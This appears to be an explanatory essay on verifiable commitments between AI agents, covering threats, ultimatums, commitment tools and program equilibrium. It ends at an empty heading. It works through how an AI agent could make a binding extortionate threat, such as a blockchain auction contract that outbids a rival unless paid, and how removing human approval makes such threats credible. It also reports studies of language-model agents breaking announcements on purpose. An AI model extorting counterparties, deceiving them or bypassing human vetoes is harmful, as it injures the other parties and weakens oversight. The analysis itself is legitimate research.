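# Verifiable commitments between AI agents: cooperation, threats and ultimatums

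## Commitments, threats, promises and ultimatums

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future choices. Economists and strategists have studied commitments since the 1950s, mostly among people, firms and states, which have few reliable ways to bind themselves. Software agents may be able to bind themselves more reliably, since another party can sometimes inspect a program or watch it run on a machine that the program's owner does not control. A commitment is verifiable if another party can check what the agent has committed to and whether the commitment is binding, without trusting the agent.

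Suppose two companies each leave their purchasing to an AI agent. A supplier will take $10,000 off the bill only if the companies place a joint order, and the agents, A and B, have to agree on how to split the saving. A offers B $3,000 and then proves that it can no longer offer more. A program caps A's payment, and neither A nor its owner can change that program before the discount expires. B had hoped for $5,000, and an hour earlier A might well have agreed to that. Now B's only alternative is nothing, so it accepts the $3,000. A did better by giving up its ability to offer more. Without the proof, B could have assumed A was bluffing and waited for a better offer.

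The same kind of program could hold A's share of the payment, so that B can safely pay first. It could also bind A to buy up, at a loss, a part that B's company badly needs, unless B gives up its whole share of the discount.

### Why nobody believes an unbound threat

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) uses a small game between two players, Row and Column, that shows how threats work. Row moves first and picks top or bottom. Column sees the move and then picks left or right.

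| Row's move | Column's reply | Row gets | Column gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| top | left | 2 | 2 |
| top | right | 0 | 0 |
| bottom | left | 1 | 3 |
| bottom | right | 3 | 1 |

Backward induction solves such a game from the last move to the first. After top, Column gets 2 from left and 0 from right, so Column goes left. After bottom, Column also goes left, which gives Column 3 rather than 1. Row foresees both replies and plays top, which gives each player 2, because bottom would give Row only 1. These plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that every move in them, including replies to moves that Row never makes, is the mover's best choice at that point.

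Column would rather have 3 points, so it announces that it will answer top with right. If Row believes this, it picks bottom, because 1 is better than 0. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only its own plan. But Row can see that once it has played top, Column would lose 2 points by going right and gain nothing. Row therefore ignores the announcement and plays top.

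Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes equilibria of this sort. A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would carry out, because it requires good choices only along the path that play actually takes (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, 2005). Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, argues that the threatener's basic problem is that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which alone makes the threat implausible.

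If Column can commit before Row moves, it can choose replies that give Row 0 after top and 1 after bottom. Row then plays bottom, and Column gets 3. Column could not get this by committing to a single move, because Row would play top against a fixed left, and a fixed right would give Column only 1. The commitment has to depend on what Row does. Harrenstein and colleagues give a recipe for finding the best conditional commitment in any two-player game. The committing player starts with the outcome it likes most and plans to answer each of the other player's alternative moves with the reply that hurts that player most. If the other player still prefers an alternative, the committing player repeats this with its next-best outcome.

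If Column faces a penalty for backing down, the penalty must exceed 2, the amount Column loses by carrying out the threat. Column does not have to be certain to carry it out. If it answers top with right more than half the time, Row's average payoff from top is below 1, and Row gives in. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same point about military deterrence, where a high enough chance of retaliation can keep the peace.

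### Schelling on giving up options

Column gained by losing the freedom to go left after top. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer can't gain by lying about them. Instead, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A commitment with a smaller penalty for breaking it wins a smaller concession. With a $1,000 bet, for example, the buyer would still be willing to pay up to $19,000.

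The seller has to see the bet, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Schelling points out that the seller can also offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, since the third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The commitment is stronger if the buyer is only an agent, with authority to spend no more than $16,000 and a board of directors that cannot meet again for months. A's payment limit in the opening case is a version of this.

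In a 1956 thought experiment, Schelling also imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. Whoever says them first sets the price, which might be $16,000 if it is the buyer or $19,000 if it is the seller. If they bargain by letter, each may commit to a price before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling called it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and thought that who can commit, and how, depends mostly on institutions. Verifiable commitments would bring software agents much closer to having such a way.

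### Promises, threats, warnings and ultimatums

A promise is a commitment to do something that the other party wants and that the promiser would otherwise be tempted not to do. Schelling observes that the "right" to be sued is a valuable legal privilege for a corporation, because it lets the company borrow money and sign contracts with people it might harm.

A threat is a conditional commitment to an act that harms the other party and that the threatener would not otherwise choose. A warning only informs the other party of a harmful act that the speaker would want to do anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a landowner who warns a trespasser by saying he will call the police, but threatens him by saying he will shoot.

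An ultimatum is an offer that its maker is bound not to improve. If the other side refuses, there is no deal, and the maker does nothing further.

A promise has to be kept if it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out only if it fails, since the target of a successful threat has already given in. Schelling even argued that no threat is too large so long as the target believes it, though that assumes nobody makes a mistake.

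Some cases are harder to classify. If a shop charges $40 for an item and the clerk has no power to give discounts, the price is an ultimatum. It isn't a threat, because a customer who walks out is as well off as if the shop had never opened. If the clerk can haggle, the price is an ordinary opening offer, however firm it looks.

A strike notice can be either a threat or a warning. Say a union will strike unless it gets $2, and management wants to pay $1.60. The notice is a warning if the members would rather strike than work for $1.60. It is a threat if they would lose more from a strike than they could gain, and management then has reason to doubt it. Schelling describes how union officials can deal with that doubt by persuading the members that management can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would bring back less, until the officials could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted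 to. The notice is then true and looks like a warning, so to tell which it is, one has to ask whether the union would have struck without that commitment. A strike goes further than an ultimatum because it stops work that would otherwise continue at the old wage. The difference is smaller where the old contract has already run out.

Some "threats" are statements that one will do what one would do anyway. For example, an electricity company tells a customer that it will cut off the power unless the customer pays the bill. The company does not want to supply electricity for free, and it would cut off people who do not pay even if it could never write to them. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a similar test for the law of duress and blackmail. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. By this test,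 the company's message is a warning. The company does not need a commitment to cut off the power, though it might want a way to prove that it means what it says.

### Worse off than what?

Calling an act harmful means comparing it with a baseline, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about which baseline to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion shows that a robber and a travel agent make proposals of the same form. Both say they will do one thing if you pay and another if you don't. In 1969 Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing such proposals with the normal or expected course of events. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money normally go unharmed, while the travel agent is making an offer because people normally don't get a holiday without paying for it.

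Comparing a proposal with what normally happens can misclassify it. Harry Frankfurt objected, as the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they normally are, yet is only making a poorer offer. Nozick himself described a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but plainly a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Later writers, above all Alan Wertheimer, have preferred the moral comparison.

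We are asking here only what the ability to commit changes, so the natural baseline is the outcome when no one can commit, and from here on "worse off" means worse off than that. In the game above, the baseline is 2 for each player. Column's bound threat pushes Row down to 1. This is extortion, which means gaining a concession by a threat that leaves the other player worse off. (Harrenstein and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any set of best commitments that players make in turn.) The post *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets similar conditions. Surrender must be worse for the victim than the default outcome, and carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either dropping it or leaving the default alone.

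This baseline has two weaknesses. First, it measures what commitment adds to a situation, but not whether the original situation was just. If the slave owner would have continued the beatings anyway, the proposal to skip one counts as an improvement. Second, the baseline is not always a single number. Without commitments, A and B could settle on almost any split of their $10,000. If they would have split it evenly, A's ultimatum cost B $2,000. An ultimatum can thus leave its target worse off, just as extortion does, even though its maker threatens only to walk away.

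### Hash commitments

Cryptographers use the word "commitment" in a narrower sense, to mean fixing a message while keeping it hidden until the sender reveals it. This can be done with a hash function, which turns any message into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the string from the message, but nobody can feasibly recover the message from the string or find a second message that produces the same string. To seal an offer of $3,000, A joins the figure to a long random number and publishes the hash of the two together. Without the random number, B could hash every plausible price and see which one matched. Later A reveals the figure and the random number, and B recomputes the hash to check that A has not switched the figure. But the hash does not make A act on the figure, so A can reveal $3,000 and then pay $4,000, or never reveal anything. The sealed figure becomes an ultimatum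 only if something else stops A from paying more, such as a deposit that A would lose by doing so or a program that controls A's money.

### Promises and threats from one tool

A binding commitment device can back a threat or a promise, and sometimes one needs the other to work. Schelling describes a game between two players, Row and Column, in which Column gets 5 if nobody commits. Row wants Column to make a different move and threatens to punish Column for refusing. The threat alone fails because Column would get 1 by refusing but 0 by complying, since Row would then take advantage of the compliance. If Row also promises not to do that, Column complies and gets 4. The promise makes complying better for Column than refusing, but it also makes the threat effective, which leaves Column worse off than if nobody had committed. Ransomware has the same structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced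 AI* (2025) points out that it becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Schelling thought it best to treat "threat" and "promise" as names for two aspects of one tactic.

That would explain why *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, predicts that credible commitments will both stabilise mutually beneficial agreements and make threats more efficient. The two uses may not benefit equally, though. Promises have an advantage because the recipient wants to verify them, whereas the target of a threat is often better off being unreachable. Schelling notes that a kidnapper who cannot contact the family cannot expect a ransom. But an agent whose promise works must still carry it out, while an agent whose threat works only has to make it believable, which verifiable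 commitment would make easier.

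## What makes an AI agent's commitment believable

Suppose A and B would have split the $10,000 saving evenly. A now threatens to buy up the whole stock of a part that B's company needs, unless B gives up its $5,000. The purchase would lose A $2,000, and the shortage would cost B's company $20,000. B will give in if it believes the threat, but it has good reason to believe it only if all of the following hold:

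- A cannot revoke the commitment, or would lose more than $2,000 by revoking it.
- B learns of the commitment while it can still comply.
- The program that carries out the threat can detect whether B has complied.
- The purchase goes ahead without anyone's fresh consent.
- B can check all of this.

### What fails without each condition

If A can revoke the commitment, B can simply refuse, and A will cancel rather than waste $2,000.

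A threat works by changing the other agent's decision, so that agent must learn of it before deciding. If B settles on the even split at noon and reads about A's threat at one o'clock, A has gained nothing by binding itself. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. It could deter only an enemy who knew about it, but it would launch after an attack whether or not the enemy knew. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä finds it inexplicable that Soviet policy was to tell outsiders so little about the system.

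The program also has to detect a refusal. Suppose it detects one with probability d, and wrongly registers one with probability f when B has complied. On average, B gets 5,000 − 20,000d dollars if it refuses and −20,000f dollars if it complies, so it should comply only if d − f is more than 0.25. A program that catches 90% of refusals fails this test if it also punishes B 70% of the time when B complies. False alarms hurt A too, since it would spend $2,000 punishing B after already getting what it wanted. Leskelä notes that weather anomalies and other unforeseen details have nearly caused nuclear launches by mistake.

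If a manager at A's company has to approve the purchase, B can refuse and count on the manager to say no. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents. But a human veto may not reassure the target much, because the human may not use it. In 2003 the operators of an automated US missile defence system had one minute to override it, but they trusted its judgement, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

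An agent also needs the means to do what it promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes language-model agents that promise things they cannot do, which makes their promises defective from the start.

If B can't check a commitment, it can't tell a bluff from a real one, and an AI agent's word alone is weak evidence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent planned privately, announced a move and then moved. Most broken announcements were planned, including over 90% of them where deception was most common. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted for all ten rounds.

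### What each tool binds

An agent can't make a threat just by publishing a hash of a message, because the hash fixes only the message's content, and the target can't read that content until the agent reveals it.

An agent has something to lose if it puts money in escrow, where an independent third party holds it until agreed conditions are met. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow as a way for the United States to commit credibly to restraint with powerful AI. The deposit can in principle be as large as necessary, but the country could break its word after getting its money back, or it might use powerful AI to steal the money back. Any politically feasible deposit may also be small compared with the potential gains from powerful AI. For A, a deposit of $2,500 would be enough, provided that the holder can find out whether A bought the stock and keeps the money if A didn't.

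A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in common. The contract holds funds and runs as written, outside its author's control. Anyone can read its code and balance, so it meets more of the conditions than most other tools, but only for assets it controls and events the blockchain records. For anything else, somebody has to report what happened, and whoever reports it in effect decides the outcome. The results of running the code can also be reversed. In 2016, attackers used a bug to drain about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and Ethereum's community altered the blockchain so that investors could recover their money.

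An agent can also show the other side its source code. Programs that read each other's code can reach agreements that programs without this access can't, but only if the published program is the one that will run. Even when the published code and instructions are the ones used, they leave much of a language model's behaviour undetermined. A could hand the negotiation to a sub-agent and publish the sub-agent's instruction never to accept less than $7,000, and B might still wonder whether a clever argument would persuade the sub-agent to accept less.

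Economists call this strategic delegation. A manager whose job is to keep a company in the market, whatever the profit, can more convincingly threaten to fight off a new competitor. Leskelä objects that a delegate as complex as its principal may be no easier to understand, and suggests training a delegate for one particular bargain while the other side watches. That is probably the best case for using fine-tuned weights as a commitment, for example by training a model further to make it stubborn about price. But the owner can retrain or replace the model later, and nobody can reliably tell from its weights what it will do in a new situation.

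Attested hardware can show which program is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot access. The processor signs a report identifying the software loaded there, and a remote party can check the signature. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that this lets someone who cannot inspect the machine confirm that it is running the expected program and not a modified one. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, the strength of this evidence depends on how trustworthy the hardware and its manufacturer are. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another way to show that a specific model produced a specific output. B could use these tools to confirm that it is dealing with a particular fine-tuned negotiator, but not to confirm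 what that negotiator will do.

Attestation does not keep the machine running, so if A owns the machine, A can switch it off after B refuses and avoid making the purchase. A spending limit still holds if the machine has the only key to A's account, because A cannot pay anyone while the machine is off. Attested hardware therefore suits an ultimatum better than a threat, unless someone other than A hosts the machine.

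*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this kind of binding from money to other actions. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to tools such as payments, bookings and email. The Airlock blocks any tool call that comes without a valid mathematical proof that the call respects an agreed contract. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agency collects a €300 fee once its agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the money goes back to the family. These limits hold even if the agent is malicious, because the Airlock's checks don't depend on its intentions.

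The Airlock mostly blocks actions. It could stop A from paying more than $3,000, but it does not force an agent to use a tool. The exception is its automatic part, which can end a contract at a deadline without anyone's approval. If someone could place a harmful act there, such as publishing a document that the Airlock holds, the arrangement would come close to meeting every condition for a threat. Because of such risks, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should need extra approval or disclosure.

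Finally, an agent can stake its reputation, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes as a valuable asset that can serve as collateral. Leskelä doubts that this works when the stakes keep rising, since most agents would be honest while little is at stake, whatever they plan to do later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an agent building a reputation for carrying out threats also has to bear the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment for them.

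| Tool | What it binds | Hard to revoke? | Target learns in time? | Can it detect the trigger? | Acts without fresh consent? | Can the target check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published hash | Content of a message | Yes | No, the content is hidden | No | No | Only after the reveal |
| Escrow | Money | Until the money goes back | If told | As far as the holder can | Yes, if the holder is independent | As far as it trusts the holder |
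| Smart contract | Assets the contract controls | Yes, barring bugs and changes to the blockchain | Yes, if it looks | Only events on the blockchain | Yes, if anyone may set it off | Yes |
| Readable code or instructions | Nothing by itself | No | If shown | Depends on its inputs | Only if the program controls the means | The text, but not what runs |
| Attested hardware | Which program runs | Not if the owner can switch it off | If it gets the report | Depends on its inputs | Yes, within the program's access | Yes, if it trusts the manufacturer |
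| Airlock | Which tool calls can run | Yes, if a third party hosts it | If shown the contract | Events its tools record | Blocks calls; acts itself only in set cases | Yes, with the same trust in hardware |
| Fine-tuned weights | A tendency | No | If told | By the model's own judgement | Yes, if the model has the tools | Barely |
| Reputation | Future business | No, but breaking one's word is costly | Yes | Only what others find out | No | Only the past record |

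### What a check leaves to trust

B could read every line of the program that caps A's payments, confirm that it is running, and still not know whether A's company has a second bank account. A check covers only the part of an arrangement that people can inspect and test. The effect of that part on the deal depends on its surroundings, which still require ordinary trust. In the travel example, a badly written contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. The checked part can also be faulty. An AI-assisted search found seven ways to make Rocq, an established proof checker, accept a proof of something false, though its developers have since fixed the bugs.

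*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proves that a specific request complies with a policy while keeping the private details hidden. The paper stresses that a valid proof doesn't show that the machine then carries out the same request. Showing this requires evidence from the moment of execution, which attested hardware might provide.

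Leskelä looks further ahead, to advanced AI systems with no effective authority above them. The essay asks which commitment mechanisms would suit many kinds of agreement and many kinds of AI system at a reasonable cost. Besides delegation and reputation, its taxonomy has four approaches:

- **Transparent minds.** AI systems could read each other's inner workings. But systems that come out of large-scale training may be as opaque as brains, and one that rebuilds itself to be readable could first have secretly changed something in its environment.
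- **A central arbitrator.** Several AI systems could jointly build a far more capable one to judge whether each of them is sincere. It might have to be enormously more capable, given that researchers still mostly fail to understand a worm with 302 neurons, and it could cost more than the agreements are worth.
- **Networks of trust.** Two agents that can't read each other may both trust a third, one because they share components and the other because of past dealings. This depends largely on which links happen to exist.
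- **Automatic devices.** A simple enough mechanism is easy to understand from outside, but it is too rigid for most interesting contracts. A clever agent may also have arranged the surroundings so that it can still defect.

Leskelä sees potentially serious drawbacks in all of these and expects some pairs of agents to be able to commit to each other much more easily than others. The doubts about reading minds seem stronger than those about automatic devices, because B can trust a spending limit without understanding A, as long as A cannot get around it.

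### What existing systems bind

Automated traders were using commitment devices on blockchains well before today's AI agents, with billions of dollars at stake. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) drew lessons from that experience. One is that whoever handles commitments can profit from them. The operator who decides the order of transactions sees them before they take effect, can simulate the results, and can insert a trade just before or after someone else's. The researchers also expected agents to compete to be the one whose commitment the others must adapt to, since that agent can take almost the whole surplus. An agent might, for example, flood the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives. Even a perfectly binding commitment can act on false information.

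The same paper compares two ways to ensure that a program runs as promised. One is to use cryptographic proof, and the other is to monitor the program's owner and penalise cheating. In 2023 most deployed systems relied on penalties, because proofs were complex and slow. Running a network the size of GPT-2 with a proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running it without one. Penalties work badly when a cheat can gain far more from a single breach than they stand to lose, and the paper mentions a $20 million loss from such an exploit.

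Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 12 systems and standards through which AI agents can find, hire and pay each other. An escrow in such a system may work exactly as designed and still pay for bad work. Seven of the 12 guard against accepting work that fails the agreed requirements, but only under extra assumptions. The other five do not guard against it at all.

The survey also tested ERC-8183, a draft escrow standard in which an evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. In the test cases, the contract paid for all 12 submissions that failed the requirements and only 8 of the 16 that met them. When an automatic check replaced the evaluator's judgement, the contract paid for none of the bad submissions but still only half of the good ones. It paid for all 16 good ones once the provider could start the check itself. The cases deliberately included misbehaving evaluators,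 so the results show possible failures but don't measure how often they happen.

A threat that depends on such a contract would have the same weakness. If the contract needs an evaluator to confirm that B has refused, B can hope that the evaluator won't confirm it, or pay the evaluator not to.

### Binding payments and binding harm

An agent can often make a promise believable just by binding itself to a payment. An ultimatum takes even less, because the agent only has to limit what it can pay. To make a threat believable, the agent has to bind itself to a harmful act, but the systems agents can use today mostly bind only what they do with money.

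Leskelä argues that committing to threats could require completely different mechanisms from committing to cooperation. A kidnapper, for example, can hardly use an enforceable contract to commit to killing the hostages. Many ways of proving one's intentions also require effort from the other side, which the target of a threat has little reason to make. The builders of a shared arbitrator could also bar agents from using it for extortion. Leskelä sees simple automatic devices as an exception because they are well suited to destructive threats but may be unable to represent a complex trade.

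With smart contracts and attested hardware, a threatener needs less help from its target, B, to make its commitment believable. The threatener can do nearly all the work and send B a short proof, which B can check in moments. B can still refuse to read it, but that is harder for an agent whose job is to read messages from trading partners.

The difference between payments and harm also matters less if A can do the harm with money alone. Suppose A puts $5,000 into a contract that burns the money (makes it unspendable for everyone) unless B gives up its share. Burning the money hurts only A, so B can ignore the threat. Burning is more useful as a penalty for backing down. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues use a traffic game in which one car has stopped and the other driver gets 6 for proceeding with caution but 7 for driving fast. If that driver commits to destroying more than 1 of its payoff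 after driving fast, caution becomes the better choice. In the same way, A could commit to burn $2,500 unless it buys up B's part, though the contract would need a reliable report of whether A had bought it.

A can hurt B directly by outbidding it at a loss. Say a licence is worth $9,000 to B and $4,000 to A, and the seller auctions it on a blockchain. B would normally win at about $4,000 and gain $5,000. A funds a contract that will bid up to $9,500, or only up to $4,000 if B first pays A $3,000. If B refuses, it gets nothing and A overpays by about $5,000. If B pays, it still gains $2,000, so it pays. The contract can detect a refusal and outbid B without any outside report, because the payment and the auction both happen on the blockchain. If A can't withdraw the funds and B sees the contract in time, this threat meets every condition with existing tools.

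The asymmetry between promises and threats is real, but it protects only targets whose interests the threatener's program cannot reach. A program that controls money can hurt anyone who is trying to buy something that a higher bidder could take, or who shares a fund that pays out only if both sides sign. A's threat to buy up the part is a borderline case, since the harmful act is a purchase, but the program has to place an order with an outside seller. Designs like the Airlock, which connect commitments to email, bookings and documents, would let programs carry out more kinds of harm.

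Being able to reverse an agent's actions would help against threats that work through money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools for this, modelled partly on how banks void fraudulent transactions. If the seller of the part could cancel A's order, B would have much less to fear. Promises would also become less believable, because an agent that had received a payment could not be sure of keeping it. Such tools would not help against physical harm, such as an injury from a robot under an agent's control, because nobody can undo it.

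## How conditional commitments help agents cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
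| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 rather than 3 if B cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each.

An unconditional promise to cooperate only hurts the agent that makes it. If A proves that it will cooperate, B still does better by defecting, which gets it 5 instead of 3 and leaves A with 0. Suppose instead that A binds itself to cooperate if B has made this same commitment, and to defect otherwise. B can now make the same commitment and get 3, or do anything else and get at most 1. A faces the same choice, so neither gains by changing only its own commitment, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. This works even if both agents are selfish and will never meet again.

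The conditional commitment is also safe to make. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a divorcing couple who face these incentives and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better. However, it is still an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers, since neither gains by switching alone.

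The condition has to refer to the other agent's commitment, because conditions on its action can be circular. If both agents promise to match each other's action, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting, and the promises don't determine which. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. To avoid these problems, they require every commitment to specify a definite action in response to each commitment the other side could make.

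### Programs that read each other

A computer program can read another program's text, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to build the commitment above. Each player submits a program. The one Tennenholtz proposes cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects if they differ. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If only one does, it defects because the texts differ, and the other player gets at most 1. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium when, as here, neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

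The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. If two developers have this idea but one leaves an extra blank line, their programs will defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". Agents from different companies would rarely cooperate this way unless the companies had agreed on the code beforehand.

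One alternative is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can check that reasoning, so it can prove P, and both cooperate. However, no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, so the search for a proof may fail against most real programs.

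Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The 1% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. On average they go about 100 levels deep before one cooperates outright, and every level above then copies it. An opponent that always defects against this program gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.04, which is less than it would get by cooperating. The program treats opponents that behave the same way alike, however their code is written. But DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that an opponent that could tell when it was in a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real game.

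Language models offer a looser way to read an opponent's strategy. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) introduces a game in which each strategy is a short document in plain English. One player can share a sum of money or keep it all, and a language model makes the decision by reading the other player's document and then applying that player's own. Of nine strategies, the one that shares with exactly those who would share with it came first. The one that always keeps the money came last, because only the strategy that always shares would share with it. The payoffs favored cooperation, since with 60 units at stake, receiving one share made up for giving about five. A language model can recognize similar strategies that are worded differently, but it can also misread a document. And when both players use "share if they would share with me", two outcomes are still consistent with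 the rule: both share, or both keep the money.

Readable code also doesn't stop agents from trying to mislead whoever reads it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other, and found both deceptive and cooperative strategies.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues show that, in principle, suitable conditional commitments let players cooperate in a game played only once. Their result resembles the "folk theorem" for repeated games, in which players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors in later rounds.

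The theorem needs two definitions. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some outcome of the game, or some random mixture of outcomes, produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its min–max value, which for player *i* is

$$v_i = \min_{\sigma_j} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_j).$$

Here σ is a player's strategy, which may be random, and *u* is the average payoff. The min–max value is what *i* gets when the other player *j* picks the strategy that is worst for *i*, and *i* responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, this value is 1 for both players, because the worst either can do to the other is defect.

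The theorem states that for any finite two-player game there is a set of commitment devices with which every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs is an equilibrium. Players may also decline to commit. The proof builds the devices explicitly. Each player submits three things:

- a target, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each;
- a number between 0 and 1;
- a fall-back action.

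If the two targets are identical, the devices add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to draw an outcome from the target. If the targets differ or either player declined to commit, both players take their fallback actions.

In equilibrium, both players submit the same target and a random number, and each draws its fall-back action from the strategy that holds the other player to its min–max value. A player can't gain by choosing its number differently, because the other player's random number still makes every draw equally likely. A player that submits a different target or declines to commit faces the other's fall-back action and gets at most its min–max value on average. The target gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to deviate.

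The shared lottery matters in games where only one player can win. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Two programs that randomise separately and do equally well can average at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. If a shared lottery picks who gives way, with equal odds, they average 5 each.

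### The same theorem supports one-sided deals

The proof doesn't require the target to be fair. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the target is for A to always cooperate and B to defect two thirds of the time. A then averages (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 3) = 1, and B averages (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 3), or about 4.33. If A rejects this target, B's device defects and A gets at most 1, so A can't gain by refusing. If B defects only 65% of the time, A averages 1.05 and is strictly better off accepting, while B still averages 4.30. Tennenholtz's programs can support the same split.

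This resembles an ultimatum that gives B nearly all the gains from cooperating. It is not extortion, because A would also get 1 if nobody could commit.

In other games the theorem does support extortion. An outcome counts as individually rational if each player gets at least its min–max value, which is what it can secure when the other player does its worst. Despite what the term suggests, this can be less than the player would get if left alone. The two values are equal in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the earlier game between Row and Column, Column's threat pushes Row down from 2 to 1. Row's min–max value is 1, so even the extorted outcome is individually rational.

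The gap can be much larger. In the purchasing example, A can refuse the joint order and buy up the part that B needs, which leaves B's company $20,000 worse off than with no deal. If B can pay A, the theorem allows an equilibrium in which B gives up its half of the saving and also pays A almost $20,000.

Kalai and colleagues call their commitment devices voluntary because each player can choose not to commit. But one player's device can still punish the other for declining to commit, just as it punishes any other deviation.

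The theorem also doesn't determine which of these equilibria the agents will reach. If A submits the equal split as its target and B submits the one-sided one, both defect because the targets differ. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the devices to an estate agent's contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one, and they expect buyer and seller to agree on one if they can talk first. That seems right when one contract is obviously fair, but talking also lets each side insist on its favourite. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes equilibrium selection as an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem. If one agent can commit before the other, it can pick the target, which makes extortion possible.

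### What unconditional commitments can't do

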